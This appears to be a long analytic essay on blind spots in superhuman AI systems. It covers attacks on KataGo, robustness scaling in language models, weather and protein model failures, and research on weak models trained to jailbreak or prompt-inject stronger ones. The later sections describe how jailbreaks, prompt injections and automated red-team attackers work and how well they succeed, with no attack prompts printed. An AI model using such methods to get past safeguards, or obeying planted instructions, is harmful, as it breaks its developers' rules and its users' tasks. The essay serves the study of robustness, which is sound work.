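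Companies rarely publish the size of their largest language models. One outside guess for 2026 is about ten trillion parameters, of which about one trillion are active for any given token. If that is right, these models have about 50,000 times as many parameters as KataGo's largest network, or about 5,000 times as many counting only active ones.

These ratios somewhat exaggerate the difference, because KataGo uses all its parameters for one game, while a language model uses its parameters for law, chemistry, programming and thousands of other subjects. Nobody knows how many of a language model's parameters contribute to any one skill.

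The Go attacks provide little evidence about the effect of network size. The largest of the KataGo networks attacked, with about 110 million parameters, was the hardest to beat at 4,096 visits, where the retrained adversary won only 47% of games. But the networks had received different amounts of training on rings, and the adversaries had different budgets. Nobody has published an attack on the last three networks in the table.

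A network can be too shallow. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, warns that one with six blocks has too few layers to perceive the whole board at once, so it may be unusually weak, even for a Go network, in positions with very large groups or capturing races. The warning is a reason to expect extra layers to help up to a point, but it also implies that deeper networks have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

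### The law of robustness

A well-known theorem seems to give more reason to expect larger networks to help. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke ask how many parameters a network needs to fit its training data smoothly, so that a small change in input causes only a small change in output. The Lipschitz constant *L* is the largest change in output per unit of change in input, so a small *L* means a smooth function.

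Suppose there are *n* training examples, each described by *d* numbers, and the targets contain some random noise. About *n* parameters are enough to fit every example. Bubeck and Sellke prove that if a network with *p* parameters fits the data more closely than the noise should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic terms,

*L* ≥ √(*nd*/*p*)

The proof assumes that the inputs are spread out much like random points in a high-dimensional space, and that the parameters are not extremely large. When *p* = *n*, the bound on *L* is √*d*. Lowering it to 1 requires *p* = *nd*, which is *d* times as many parameters as fitting alone requires. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, fitting the data takes 60,000 parameters, and fitting them smoothly takes 47 million.

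The theorem only covers networks that fit the noise in their data, which means partly memorising individual examples. KataGo's current training run has generated 5.4 billion rows of data, far more than any of its networks has parameters, so the networks could hardly have memorised them. Language models also usually train on many more tokens than they have parameters. The theorem therefore places no clear limit on either kind of system, and it doesn't show that KataGo is fragile because it falls short of this threshold or that a large enough language model would be safe.

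It also gives only a necessary condition. A network that fits the noise needs at least *nd* parameters to be smooth, but having that many doesn't guarantee smoothness.

In Go, one liberty can decide which side wins a race, so a perfect evaluation has to jump when a single stone changes. KataGo's estimate stays near 99% while the ring runs out of liberties. Its problem with rings is that it responds too little to a change that matters, not that it lacks smoothness, and a smoother evaluation could make the same mistake. The law is more relevant to attacks that change the answer by adding something meaningless to the input.

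### What size does for language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran attacks of that kind on models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They used Pythia, a family of research models built for comparing sizes, and the more capable Qwen2.5 family.

Most of the tests were yes-or-no classifications. The models had to recognise spam or positive film reviews, compare replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, check whether two strings matched, or say whether one word was longer than another. In another test, chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests. Small and large models were often about equally accurate on ordinary inputs. On spam, for example, accuracy was at least 98% for the smallest Pythia model and 99% for the largest.

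The attacks appended a short string of tokens to the input. The simplest tried random strings. A stronger one, GCG, starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly uses the model's gradients to replace tokens with ones that make the wrong answer more likely. A third, BEAST, builds the string one token at a time without gradients. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that mistakes it already made were not attributed to the attack.

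Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the word-length comparison task. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly uneven. Robustness improved steadily with size only on refusing harmful requests, and Howe and colleagues think this improvement occurred because those chat models had already received safety training.

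The attacker's success rate rose smoothly with the compute used, for every model size and every attack. Larger models always took more total compute to attack, because every attempt involves running the model. They usually also took more relative to their pretraining compute.

### What size does for repairs

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on successful attacks, using Pythia models of up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

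Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more compute overall because each round uses more compute in a large model. For blind spots caused by scarce data, though, the number of examples arguably matters more than the compute. If larger models need fewer examples, the situations they still haven't learned should be rarer ones.

Larger models also generalised better, within limits. After training on strings at the end of the input, they kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning. A person could ignore a meaningless string equally easily in any of these places. KataGo had similar trouble with variants of the ring, although Howe and colleagues' result suggests that larger models can handle a wider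 range of variants after a single repair.

For each model size, they also measured how much compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender used more compute for training. On a graph where each step along either axis is a doubling, a slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double their compute whenever the defender does. All the slopes were below 1. At a slope of 0.7, for example, the attacker would need only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as much compute to keep up with a defender who had doubled theirs.

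With larger models, attackers needed more compute to overcome any given amount of defensive compute. Howe and colleagues project that, if this trend continues, defence will eventually take less compute than attack. Their projection rests on models about a thousandth the size of the largest ones in use now.

A defender also trains a model once, whereas these attackers have to optimise a new string for each input. The Go adversaries learned a strategy that then worked in game after game. This difference is one reason finding attacks took more compute than defending against them in Go, while the slopes for language models favour the attacker.

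None of these classifiers was superhuman, and the inputs were strings that no ordinary user would type. The study is good evidence about how the effort needed to force errors changes with model size, but much weaker evidence about natural-looking situations like the ring. Howe and colleagues also describe mixed results from earlier work. Larger image classifiers tend to be more robust, but researchers who measured the trend concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem. Among language models, attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often work better against larger models.

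### How much search protects a Go engine

More search helped KataGo only a little against some attacks and a great deal against others. To make the gains easier to compare, the last column below converts Tseng and colleagues' win rates into rating points. It shows how many points KataGo gained on each adversary for every doubling of its search.

| Target | Attack | Adversary's wins, less search | Adversary's wins, more search | KataGo's gain per doubling |
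|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no repair | Original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | about 40 |
| KataGo December 2023 | Ring variant | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | about 70 |
| KataGo May 2024 | Large ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | about 40 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | about 30 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with stones in atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | about 270 |
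| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring after early passes | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | about 300 |

For comparison, KataGo's developers estimate that doubling an engine's speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 points against other KataGo networks. That estimate comes from games with hundreds of playouts per move, and extra search usually helps less as the search grows, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo in the rows that start at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues more directly compared the search a network needs to beat an adversary with the search it needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The repaired networks needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves, but extra search was effective against the gift attack and the attack with stones in atari.

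How far ahead the engine must look probably explains much of this. The gift attack does its damage within two or three moves, whereas a ring can be doomed for dozens of moves before the attacker captures it.

At 40 points per doubling, cutting the original attack's win rate from 72% to 5% would take about 17 more doublings of the visit count, to over a trillion visits per move. hzyhhzy reports about 5,000 visits a second on a fast consumer graphics card for a 28-block network playing Gomoku, another game played on a grid. At that speed, each move would take more than eight years. The extrapolation is crude, partly because the 72% comes from only 50 games, but extra search would still be useless against that attack even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten.

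Attacks took more compute to train when the target searched more. When the target used four times as many visits, the adversary that leaves its stones in atari needed slightly more than four times as much compute, mainly because each practice game required more. Its progress then stalled at higher levels of search. Once the original ring adversary had found the right kind of ring, however, its success quickly carried over to much deeper searches, so search gave the unrepaired engine little protection.

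### Search in chess and on small boards

In chess, Fluri and colleagues found that eight times as much search reduced Leela's contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. On logarithmic scales, the number of contradictions fell along nearly a straight line as search increased, so it is roughly proportional to 1/*N*^*a*, where *N* is the number of visits. The two factors imply that *a* is between 0.53 and 0.91. If this trend continued, contradictions would keep getting rarer but never disappear, and making them a thousand times rarer would take between 2,000 and almost 500,000 times as much search.

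A better method of finding failures can cancel such gains. With Leela at 1,600 visits, random sampling found a gap of more than 0.5 on about 0.05% of pawnless boards. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the boards with the largest gaps and varies them, found one on 0.2% to 0.5%, several times the rate that random sampling had found at 400 visits. A tester who switched to the genetic algorithm would have found failures more often than before, even though random sampling alone showed Leela improving with the extra search.

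Long analysis does correct individual errors. In February 2026, KataGo's developers expanded their opening books for the small 9-by-9 board by about 70%, which resolved various blind spots and changed some lines from drawn to won or lost, or vice versa. But search alone had not been enough to produce good books. In a podcast interview adapted by Go Magic, Wu recalls that KataGo kept refuting its own play on this board, so he spent months training a special network on positions it had misjudged. Even so, he says, many side lines still have questionable evaluations.

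### Reasoning in language models

Reasoning might help a language model more than search helps KataGo, because a model that reasons can change its method. KataGo's search can only try moves and run the same network again. It doesn't count a ring's liberties one by one. A language model that gets a question wrong at first can work through it in steps, write a program to check the answer, or try another approach.

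When a Go search reaches the end of a game, the rules determine who won. A model reasoning about a legal dispute or a research plan has no equivalent check, and the same network that made a mistake also has to detect it.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, while varying how long the models thought. More thinking generally made attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, even though the models had not been trained on the attacks. That looks more like KataGo's response to the gift attack than its response to rings. The exceptions included harmful requests where it was unclear what the rules allowed, perhaps because more thinking may just help a model justify complying when a rule is ambiguous.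 Zaremba and colleagues also found that attackers could target the reasoning itself, for instance by getting a model to think less.

Later work narrowed the result. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) confirmed that longer reasoning can also protect smaller open models, but only if attackers can't see the reasoning. When they could see it, longer reasoning made the models less robust, since each extra step was another place where something harmful could appear. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models without an attacker on simple tasks, such as counting problems with irrelevant details added, and found that some models did worse the longer they reasoned because the details distracted them.

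These models are now old, and newer ones may handle such questions easily, but the experiments still show that more thinking can hurt performance. They also mostly tested known attacks. In Go, improved systems that resisted known attacks looked much less secure once a new adversary trained against them. A fair test of reasoning would also let the attacker train against the reasoning model.

### Whether scale counts against the prediction

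Scale counts against part of the prediction. Larger language models learn a repair from fewer examples and apply it more widely, so their blind spots may be less likely to survive repair. They also take more compute to attack, so a small search may be less likely to find their failures. As models grow, an outsider with a fixed compute budget may become unable to find any, which for some purposes is as good as there being none.

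The evidence against the existence of blind spots is much weaker. Size alone did not reliably protect language models, and some ring attacks kept working at search budgets far beyond what superhuman play requires. Critics who blame the blind spots on the small size of Go engines would need to show that attacks on a very large system find nothing even when the attacker's budget grows in proportion to the system, and nobody has reported such a result.

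The attack budget is likely to grow in one important case, when developers train one model against another that grades it. A larger model usually gets a longer training run, so the search for the grader's mistakes expands along with the grader. An attack's cost as a fraction of the system's cost then matters more than the dollar amount.

Thinking time is easier to assess than network size, because a supervisor can vary it without building a new model. The supervisor can take questions that the model got wrong and whose answers are known, rerun them with different amounts of thinking time, and compare the improvement with that on ordinary hard questions. If the errors disappear at least as quickly, longer reasoning is probably a good remedy. If they persist, as KataGo's trouble with rings did, while everything else improves, the supervisor needs a different model or a different kind of check.

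## Failures of AI systems that outperform people outside games

Weather models and protein models outperform the best alternatives at their tasks. They learn from records of the physical world, not from a game or by playing against themselves, and they do not search through moves. If blind spots come from something peculiar to game engines, these systems should be largely free of them.

People can also find errors in both fields. Forecasters can compare a forecast with the actual weather within days, and chemists can check a predicted protein structure against laboratory measurements or a detailed simulation.

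### How good the hurricane models are

A conventional weather model solves the equations that govern the atmosphere's motion. An AI weather model instead learns from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead. To forecast the coming days, it repeats this step, starting each time from its previous prediction.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's hurricane model. In 2023 and 2024, its forecasts of a storm's position five days ahead were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based system. Its forecasts of wind strength were also more accurate than those of a specialised high-resolution hurricane model.

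The model has kept its lead in the 2026 season. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, the model's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, and its wind strength forecasts were as accurate as the center's. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana.

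DeepMind's model counts as superhuman at predicting storm tracks because, on average, it outperforms the official forecasters, who are experts and can consult it along with all the other models. Its margin over them slightly overstates its advantage, because the forecasters give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts from changing sharply every six hours.

### Training without the strongest storms

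Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how an AI weather model forecasts storms stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, an earlier model that took little enough compute to train many times.

Hurricanes are graded from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger ones have lower air pressure at the centre. The team removed every training sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This cut the data by a quarter and removed nearly all storms of Category 3 and above. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept every strong storm. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They ran 5,100 forecasts per version for each starting stage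 of the storms.

The control version did about as well as one trained on all the data, so the smaller training set was not a problem in itself. The version trained without strong storms failed consistently. As a storm approached the 988 threshold, its predicted strengthening slowed sharply. When a forecast began after the storm had crossed the threshold, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, all of the model's forecasts showed the storm weakening at first and never exceeding a moderate Category 3.

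The usual scores showed none of this. The version trained without strong storms was as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker storms and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms. The experiment illustrates the argument that averages can hide a gap, and the researchers knew this gap's size and location because they had created it.

A competent forecaster would probably have avoided the error, since the physics of a hurricane doesn't change at Category 3. But the error is better described as a failure to extrapolate than as a blind spot. The researchers created the gap in the training data, and the version trained on strong storms predicted them fairly well, though it somewhat underestimated their strength.

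Two further versions were trained without the strong storms of one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both predicted that every Category 5 storm tested in that basin would intensify, and many of their forecasts reached Category 5 pressures. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as the version trained on all the data.

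Strong storms from outside the tropics did not help in the same way. The version that failed was trained on many of them, with pressures just as low, but they draw energy from a different process. Varied data therefore helped when it included the same mechanism in another place, but similarly low pressures alone were not enough. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies this idea to the unprecedented rain that fell on Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast, another AI model, predicted well.

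*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall model that generated storms longer and more intense than any in its training data. Its developers had also withheld the most extreme storms from training, and the generated storms extended towards the most extreme of those. Its task was easier than FourCastNet's, though, because its input specified that each storm belonged to an extreme type, while FourCastNet had to infer this from the state of the atmosphere.

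### Weather beyond the historical record

Weather also goes beyond the range of AI models' training data when it breaks a record. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected all the local monthly records for heat, cold and wind that were broken in 2020, including 162,751 for heat. These are not independent events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring places. In ordinary conditions, most of the AI models they tested beat the European physics-based model on temperature, and all of them beat it on wind. On records, the physics-based model did better at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old record.

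Much of this apparent blind spot may come from the test. The AI models in the study each give a single forecast, and their training rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 38°C or 42°C with equal probability, and the record is 41°C. The best forecast of the average is 40°C, which is two degrees too low whenever the record is broken. The physics-based model gives one possible course of the weather instead of an average, so it sometimes reaches the extreme.

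Two studies from October 2026 tested AI models that produce a range of forecasts with probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models with the European physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The researchers scored every case, whether or not a record was broken, so that false alarms counted as well as misses. Three days ahead, the two AI models' errors in predicting whether a heat record would be broken were 24% and 21% lower than the ensemble's.

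Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based ensemble's share down to similar levels, but the AI models still beat the corrected ensemble in 279 of 280 comparisons across different scores, thresholds and forecast lengths.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models on weather that broke the old records by larger margins. The models kept their advantage for heat and cold at almost every margin, but their advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme. The paper also re-examined forecasts from models that produce a single forecast and found that the ranking could reverse depending on which dataset was taken as the true weather.

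Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. To avoid selecting cases by outcome, they repeated their test on cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physics-based model still did better. They also expected models that give probabilities to have similar trouble, but that prediction has failed for heat. Both October studies tested these models only on 2022, so the details could differ in another year.

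Researchers looked hard for the failure that theory predicted on heat records, and current models did not have it. Nature chose the cases, however, and nobody searched adversarially for the weather on which the models would do worst. The same objection about selection does not apply to the Go results, because the adversary's win rate counts every game it played, including those in which KataGo saved its ring.

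### Weak winds, sudden turns and false measurements

AI weather models have persistently underestimated hurricanes' strongest winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that one DeepMind model forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated their peak winds. According to Lowry, the European forecasting centre's own AI model was less accurate on wind strength that year than a simple forecast from past averages would have been.

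A coarse grid cannot show the narrow band of extreme wind near a storm's centre, so the models learned from data in which those winds were already too weak. Forecasters know about this fault and can allow for it, so it is part of an uneven profile of strengths and weaknesses. It has also been fairly easy to fix. Alet and colleagues added a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms to the training data, and their model then beat the specialised one on wind strength. The European centre's developers introduced a simple correction in August 2026 that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 season.

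The best candidate for a true blind spot in weather forecasting is the typhoon that suddenly changes direction. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined forecasts from 2020 to 2024 by Pangu-Weather, an AI model that gives a single forecast. Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Predicting these turns is part of track forecasting, the skill for which people value the model.

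But the objection about averages also applies here. If a storm might or might not turn, the average track runs between the two possible paths, and a study that selects storms that did turn will make that forecast look bad. Repeating the comparison on DeepMind's current model, and including storms that seemed likely to turn but didn't, would show whether the weakness is real.

In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), moderate random noise in the starting data displaced the middle of the predicted track but left its start and end accurate. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that subtle changes chosen by an attacker can mislead models such as GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model. As in Go, ordinary disturbances reveal much less than a deliberate search. But the attacker gives the weather model false measurements, whereas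 KataGo receives the true board position. The attack therefore reveals a security problem but provides little evidence about whether the model misjudges any real state of the atmosphere.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Proteins are folded chains of amino acids. Many have a pocket that holds a smaller molecule, called a ligand, and many drugs work by occupying such a pocket. A co-folding model predicts the shape of the protein and the position of the ligand together. The best-known model, AlphaFold 3, places the ligand within 2 ångströms (about the width of an atom) of its real position in roughly 81% of cases on a standard test, compared with 38% for the previous best method. When given the pocket's location, it reaches 93%, compared with about 60% for a traditional physics-based program.

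Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed proteins so that the ligand should no longer fit and checked whether the models' predictions changed. They began with a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids hold it in the binding pocket. The team replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP with glycine, which has almost no side chain; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket; or with whatever differed most from the original in size and polarity. In other tests they altered the ligand instead.

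The table compares the predictions of AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 with physical simulations of the altered molecules, which were run to find out what should happen.

| Change | Ligand stays bound in simulation | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket emptied with glycine | 42% | All four models kept ATP in place |
| Pocket filled with phenylalanine | 0% | Two kept ATP entirely inside; the others stayed biased towards the pocket |
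| Pocket given opposite properties | 0% | All four kept ATP in the pocket |
| ATP's negative part made strongly positive | 0% | Two moved it partly out; two barely moved it |
| One methyl group added to glucose, in another protein | 81% | Three kept it in place; Chai-1 moved it out |

The simulations are only a rough guide, since even unaltered ATP was bound just 61% of the time in them. But they affect how two of the tests should be interpreted. Some real binding remains after the pocket is emptied, so keeping ATP there is not clearly an error. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with responding correctly to the first change to glucose, but their own simulation suggests that the glucose should usually have stayed. The filled and inverted pockets provide much stronger evidence of error. Several of those predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

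The team then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs, using the same three pocket changes. Among its high-confidence predictions, the model placed the ligand correctly for 78% of the intact pairs. After the changes, it still placed the ligand there in 42% to 52% of cases. The confidence score was little help in identifying the predictions that should have changed. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a related insensitivity to mutations when models predict the shape of the protein alone.

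Masters and colleagues suggest that the failures arise because co-folding models look up related proteins and known structures. Changing a few amino acids probably returns the same relatives, so much of the input stays the same. Relying on these relatives works in nearly all ordinary cases, as KataGo's way of counting liberties does, because close relatives usually bind the same ligand in the same way. A shortage of training data does not seem to explain which proteins the models fail on. The team found no correlation between the number of training examples and a model's sensitivity to the changes, and three of the four models also failed on a protein that was not in their training data.

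A competent chemist could not match AlphaFold 3's usual precision by eye, but would see that 11 bulky rings leave no room for ATP. The failure can also be reproduced at will, so it is closer to a true blind spot than anything in the weather studies. It could be called extrapolation, because natural proteins seldom undergo 11 such changes at once. A co-folding model also has to put the ligand somewhere, even if it binds nowhere, so placing it in the pocket is not quite a prediction that it binds. Overlapping atoms are still an error, however, and the case is less artificial than it sounds because protein engineers deliberately alter binding sites.

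### What a test in mathematics would need

The weather and protein results don't show whether a model that proves hard theorems also makes elementary errors in the same branch of mathematics. Proofs that have passed a proof assistant can't show this either, because the assistant rejects any attempt with a wrong step. A model could fail every time at some simple kind of argument but prove the theorem another way, and the finished proof would contain no sign of the failure.

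A better test would use the attempts that the checker rejects. Researchers could sort them by the kind of step that failed, write new elementary problems that need the same step, and test whether the model fails on those too. An error that persists across many versions of an easy problem would be a blind spot, and mathematicians could confirm it as firmly as Go players can confirm that a ring of stones is lost.

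### How far the pattern reaches

The protein results make it hard to argue that only game engines have such failures. Co-folding models are not trained through self-play, and a few chemists found the fault by testing a change that ought to matter, without needing thousands of GPU-days. However, these models outperform other programs at placing ligands, not people at judging whether a ligand binds at all. The evidence for a blind spot in a strictly superhuman system is therefore still much stronger in Go.

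In weather forecasting, by contrast, the model with the clearest advantage over human experts has no demonstrated blind spot. Two weaknesses that critics considered basic to AI forecasting shrank when developers changed what the models learned to predict or added the right data. In Go, repairs of that kind kept failing once someone trained a new adversary. Nobody has tested a repaired weather model this way under realistic weather conditions, for instance by searching a physics-based simulation for the plausible storms that the AI model gets most wrong.

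The difference may come from the range of outcomes in the training data. Weather records include storms that strengthen and fade, but a co-folding model learns from structures in which the ligand did bind, so it presumably sees few cases in which the right answer is that the ligand does not bind. If so, adding examples of failed binding to the training data should help a great deal. Testing the model on new kinds of altered pocket, kept out of training, would show whether it had learned the chemistry or only the added examples.

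## Weak attackers against strong models

The adversary that beats KataGo by capturing its rings of stones plays Go at about the level of a novice, though KataGo beats every professional. If language models are similar, a small model could make a far more capable one fail, and developers could not count on general progress to protect their systems.

Researchers have tested this mostly with two kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in something the model reads, such as a web page, to divert the model from its user's task.

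Neither jailbreaks nor prompt injections match the ring weakness exactly. KataGo loses at the task it is superhuman at, whereas a jailbroken model may do its task well and only break a rule. Prompt injections come closer, because a competent assistant would not obey a stranger's note in a document, but models have not been shown to resist manipulation better than people do. Still, these studies measure how capable an attacker of language models needs to be, which the Go results can't show.

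### How well general ability predicts success

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) The 29 targets ranged from models with about a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. The attackers were 22 open models that the team had retrained not to refuse the task. They used four existing methods and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pair, the team kept the result of the most successful method.

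An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its general ability, measured by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from physics to law. Success was more closely related to scores in social-science subjects such as psychology than to scores in science and engineering, perhaps because these attacks rely on persuasion.

More capable targets were harder to break. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target declined slowly until the target's score reached about 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and then dropped sharply. The fitted curve accounts for 83% of the variation among targets, excluding four early Llama models from Meta, which were much harder to break than their scores would suggest.

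To predict success for a particular pair, Panfilov and colleagues use the logit, which converts a share *p* between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A share of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and the logit grows without limit as the share approaches 1. The capability gap *δ* is the difference between the two models' exam scores on this scale, and the predicted attack success rate follows a straight line in it:

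*δ* = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success rate) = *kδ* + *b*

Here *k* sets how quickly success changes with the gap, and *b* sets the success rate when the gap is 0, meaning the two models are equally capable. The team fitted a line to each target, and the median line has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, which gives a success rate of 31% at a gap of 0.

If an attacker scores 0.62 and its target scores 0.85, the gap between their logits is 0.490 − 1.735 = −1.245. The line gives a logit of 1.73 × (−1.245) − 0.79 = −2.94, which converts to 1/(1 + e^2.94), so the attacker would succeed at least once in its 25 attempts on about 5% of harmful requests.

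The same line gives a forecast for human testers, who Panfilov and colleagues assume would score 0.898 on the exam. A person would succeed on 49% of requests against the target that scores 0.85, 11% against a future target that scores 0.95, and less than 1% against one that scores 0.99.

This forecast is shaky. An exam score is a crude measure of how well a person finds flaws, and near the top of the scale a difference of a few points greatly changes the prediction. The four methods in the study also don't account for people remembering an attack that worked and reusing it elsewhere. Even if the forecast is right, a falling success rate could mean either that models have fewer flaws or that testers have become too weak to find them.

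The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* seems to contradict the gap study. Using attacks from a public contest, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its robustness (R² = 0.097). This may be partly because Panfilov and colleagues compared very weak models with very strong ones, while the contest probably covered a narrower range. The institute attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much work developers put into safeguards. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, likewise says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that some people had expected smarter models to become hard to jailbreak on their own, but that this has not been the main source of progress.

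Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training made the early Llama models robust, which fits this explanation. General ability may therefore predict a lot across models of very different strength, but much less among the leading ones.

### Training a weak attacker on a strong target

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework could miss a weak model trained to attack, because the training might hardly change its exam score. The Go adversary is this kind of attacker, since it trained through millions of queries to an engine that never changed.

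In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a language model of only 4 billion parameters to attack other models with prompt injections, including GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, which OpenAI released this year. Training the attacker directly against either model left its success rate at 0%, because none of its early attempts worked and it had no successes to learn from. The team then trained it against easier models first, much as the Go adversary had started with early versions of KataGo. After that, it succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

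Other teams have turned weak attackers into strong ones. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), training cut the average number of attempts before a first success from 52.3 to 1.3. The table shows success rates before and after training, including results from *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). The first three rows count success within ten attempts, so they are not comparable with the rest.

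| Study | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 93.8% |
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0% | 45.0% |
| Yin and colleagues | Muse-Spark-1.2, with an attacker already trained on other models | 35.5% | 82.3% |
| *David vs. Goliath* | Very hard tasks not used in training | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* | Attack goals used in training | 33.9% | 85% |
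| *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* | New attack goals | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The last two rows suggest that much of what an attacker learns is specific to its training. Some of it still carries over to new targets. Yin and colleagues' attacker, trained against Terra, also succeeded against six models it had never faced, including the newer GPT-6-Luna, where it reached a 47.3% success rate within ten attempts. The Go adversary did much worse against engines it had not trained on, although a Go game gives the attacker only one attempt. The third row shows both effects, since the attacker started with some useful skill and then more than doubled its success rate by training on the new target.

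These results also show how easily a search can miss a weakness. The success rate against Luna was 87.5% when Yin and colleagues used one easy model for the first stage of training, but 1.4% when they used another. A team that had tried only the second model might have concluded that Luna was nearly secure.

### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published attempt to train an attacker, an OpenAI model also called GPT-Red. The model learns through a form of self-play against defending models. It earns a reward when a defender fails. The defenders earn rewards for resisting and for finishing their original tasks, so they gain nothing by refusing every task. Training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models.

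GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, so it was never a weak attacker, but the experiments help separate general skill from search. On scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, an untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as human contestants when it could not query the target, and much better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red, which had also trained to use such feedback, did best. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the public announcement in July, reports that the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

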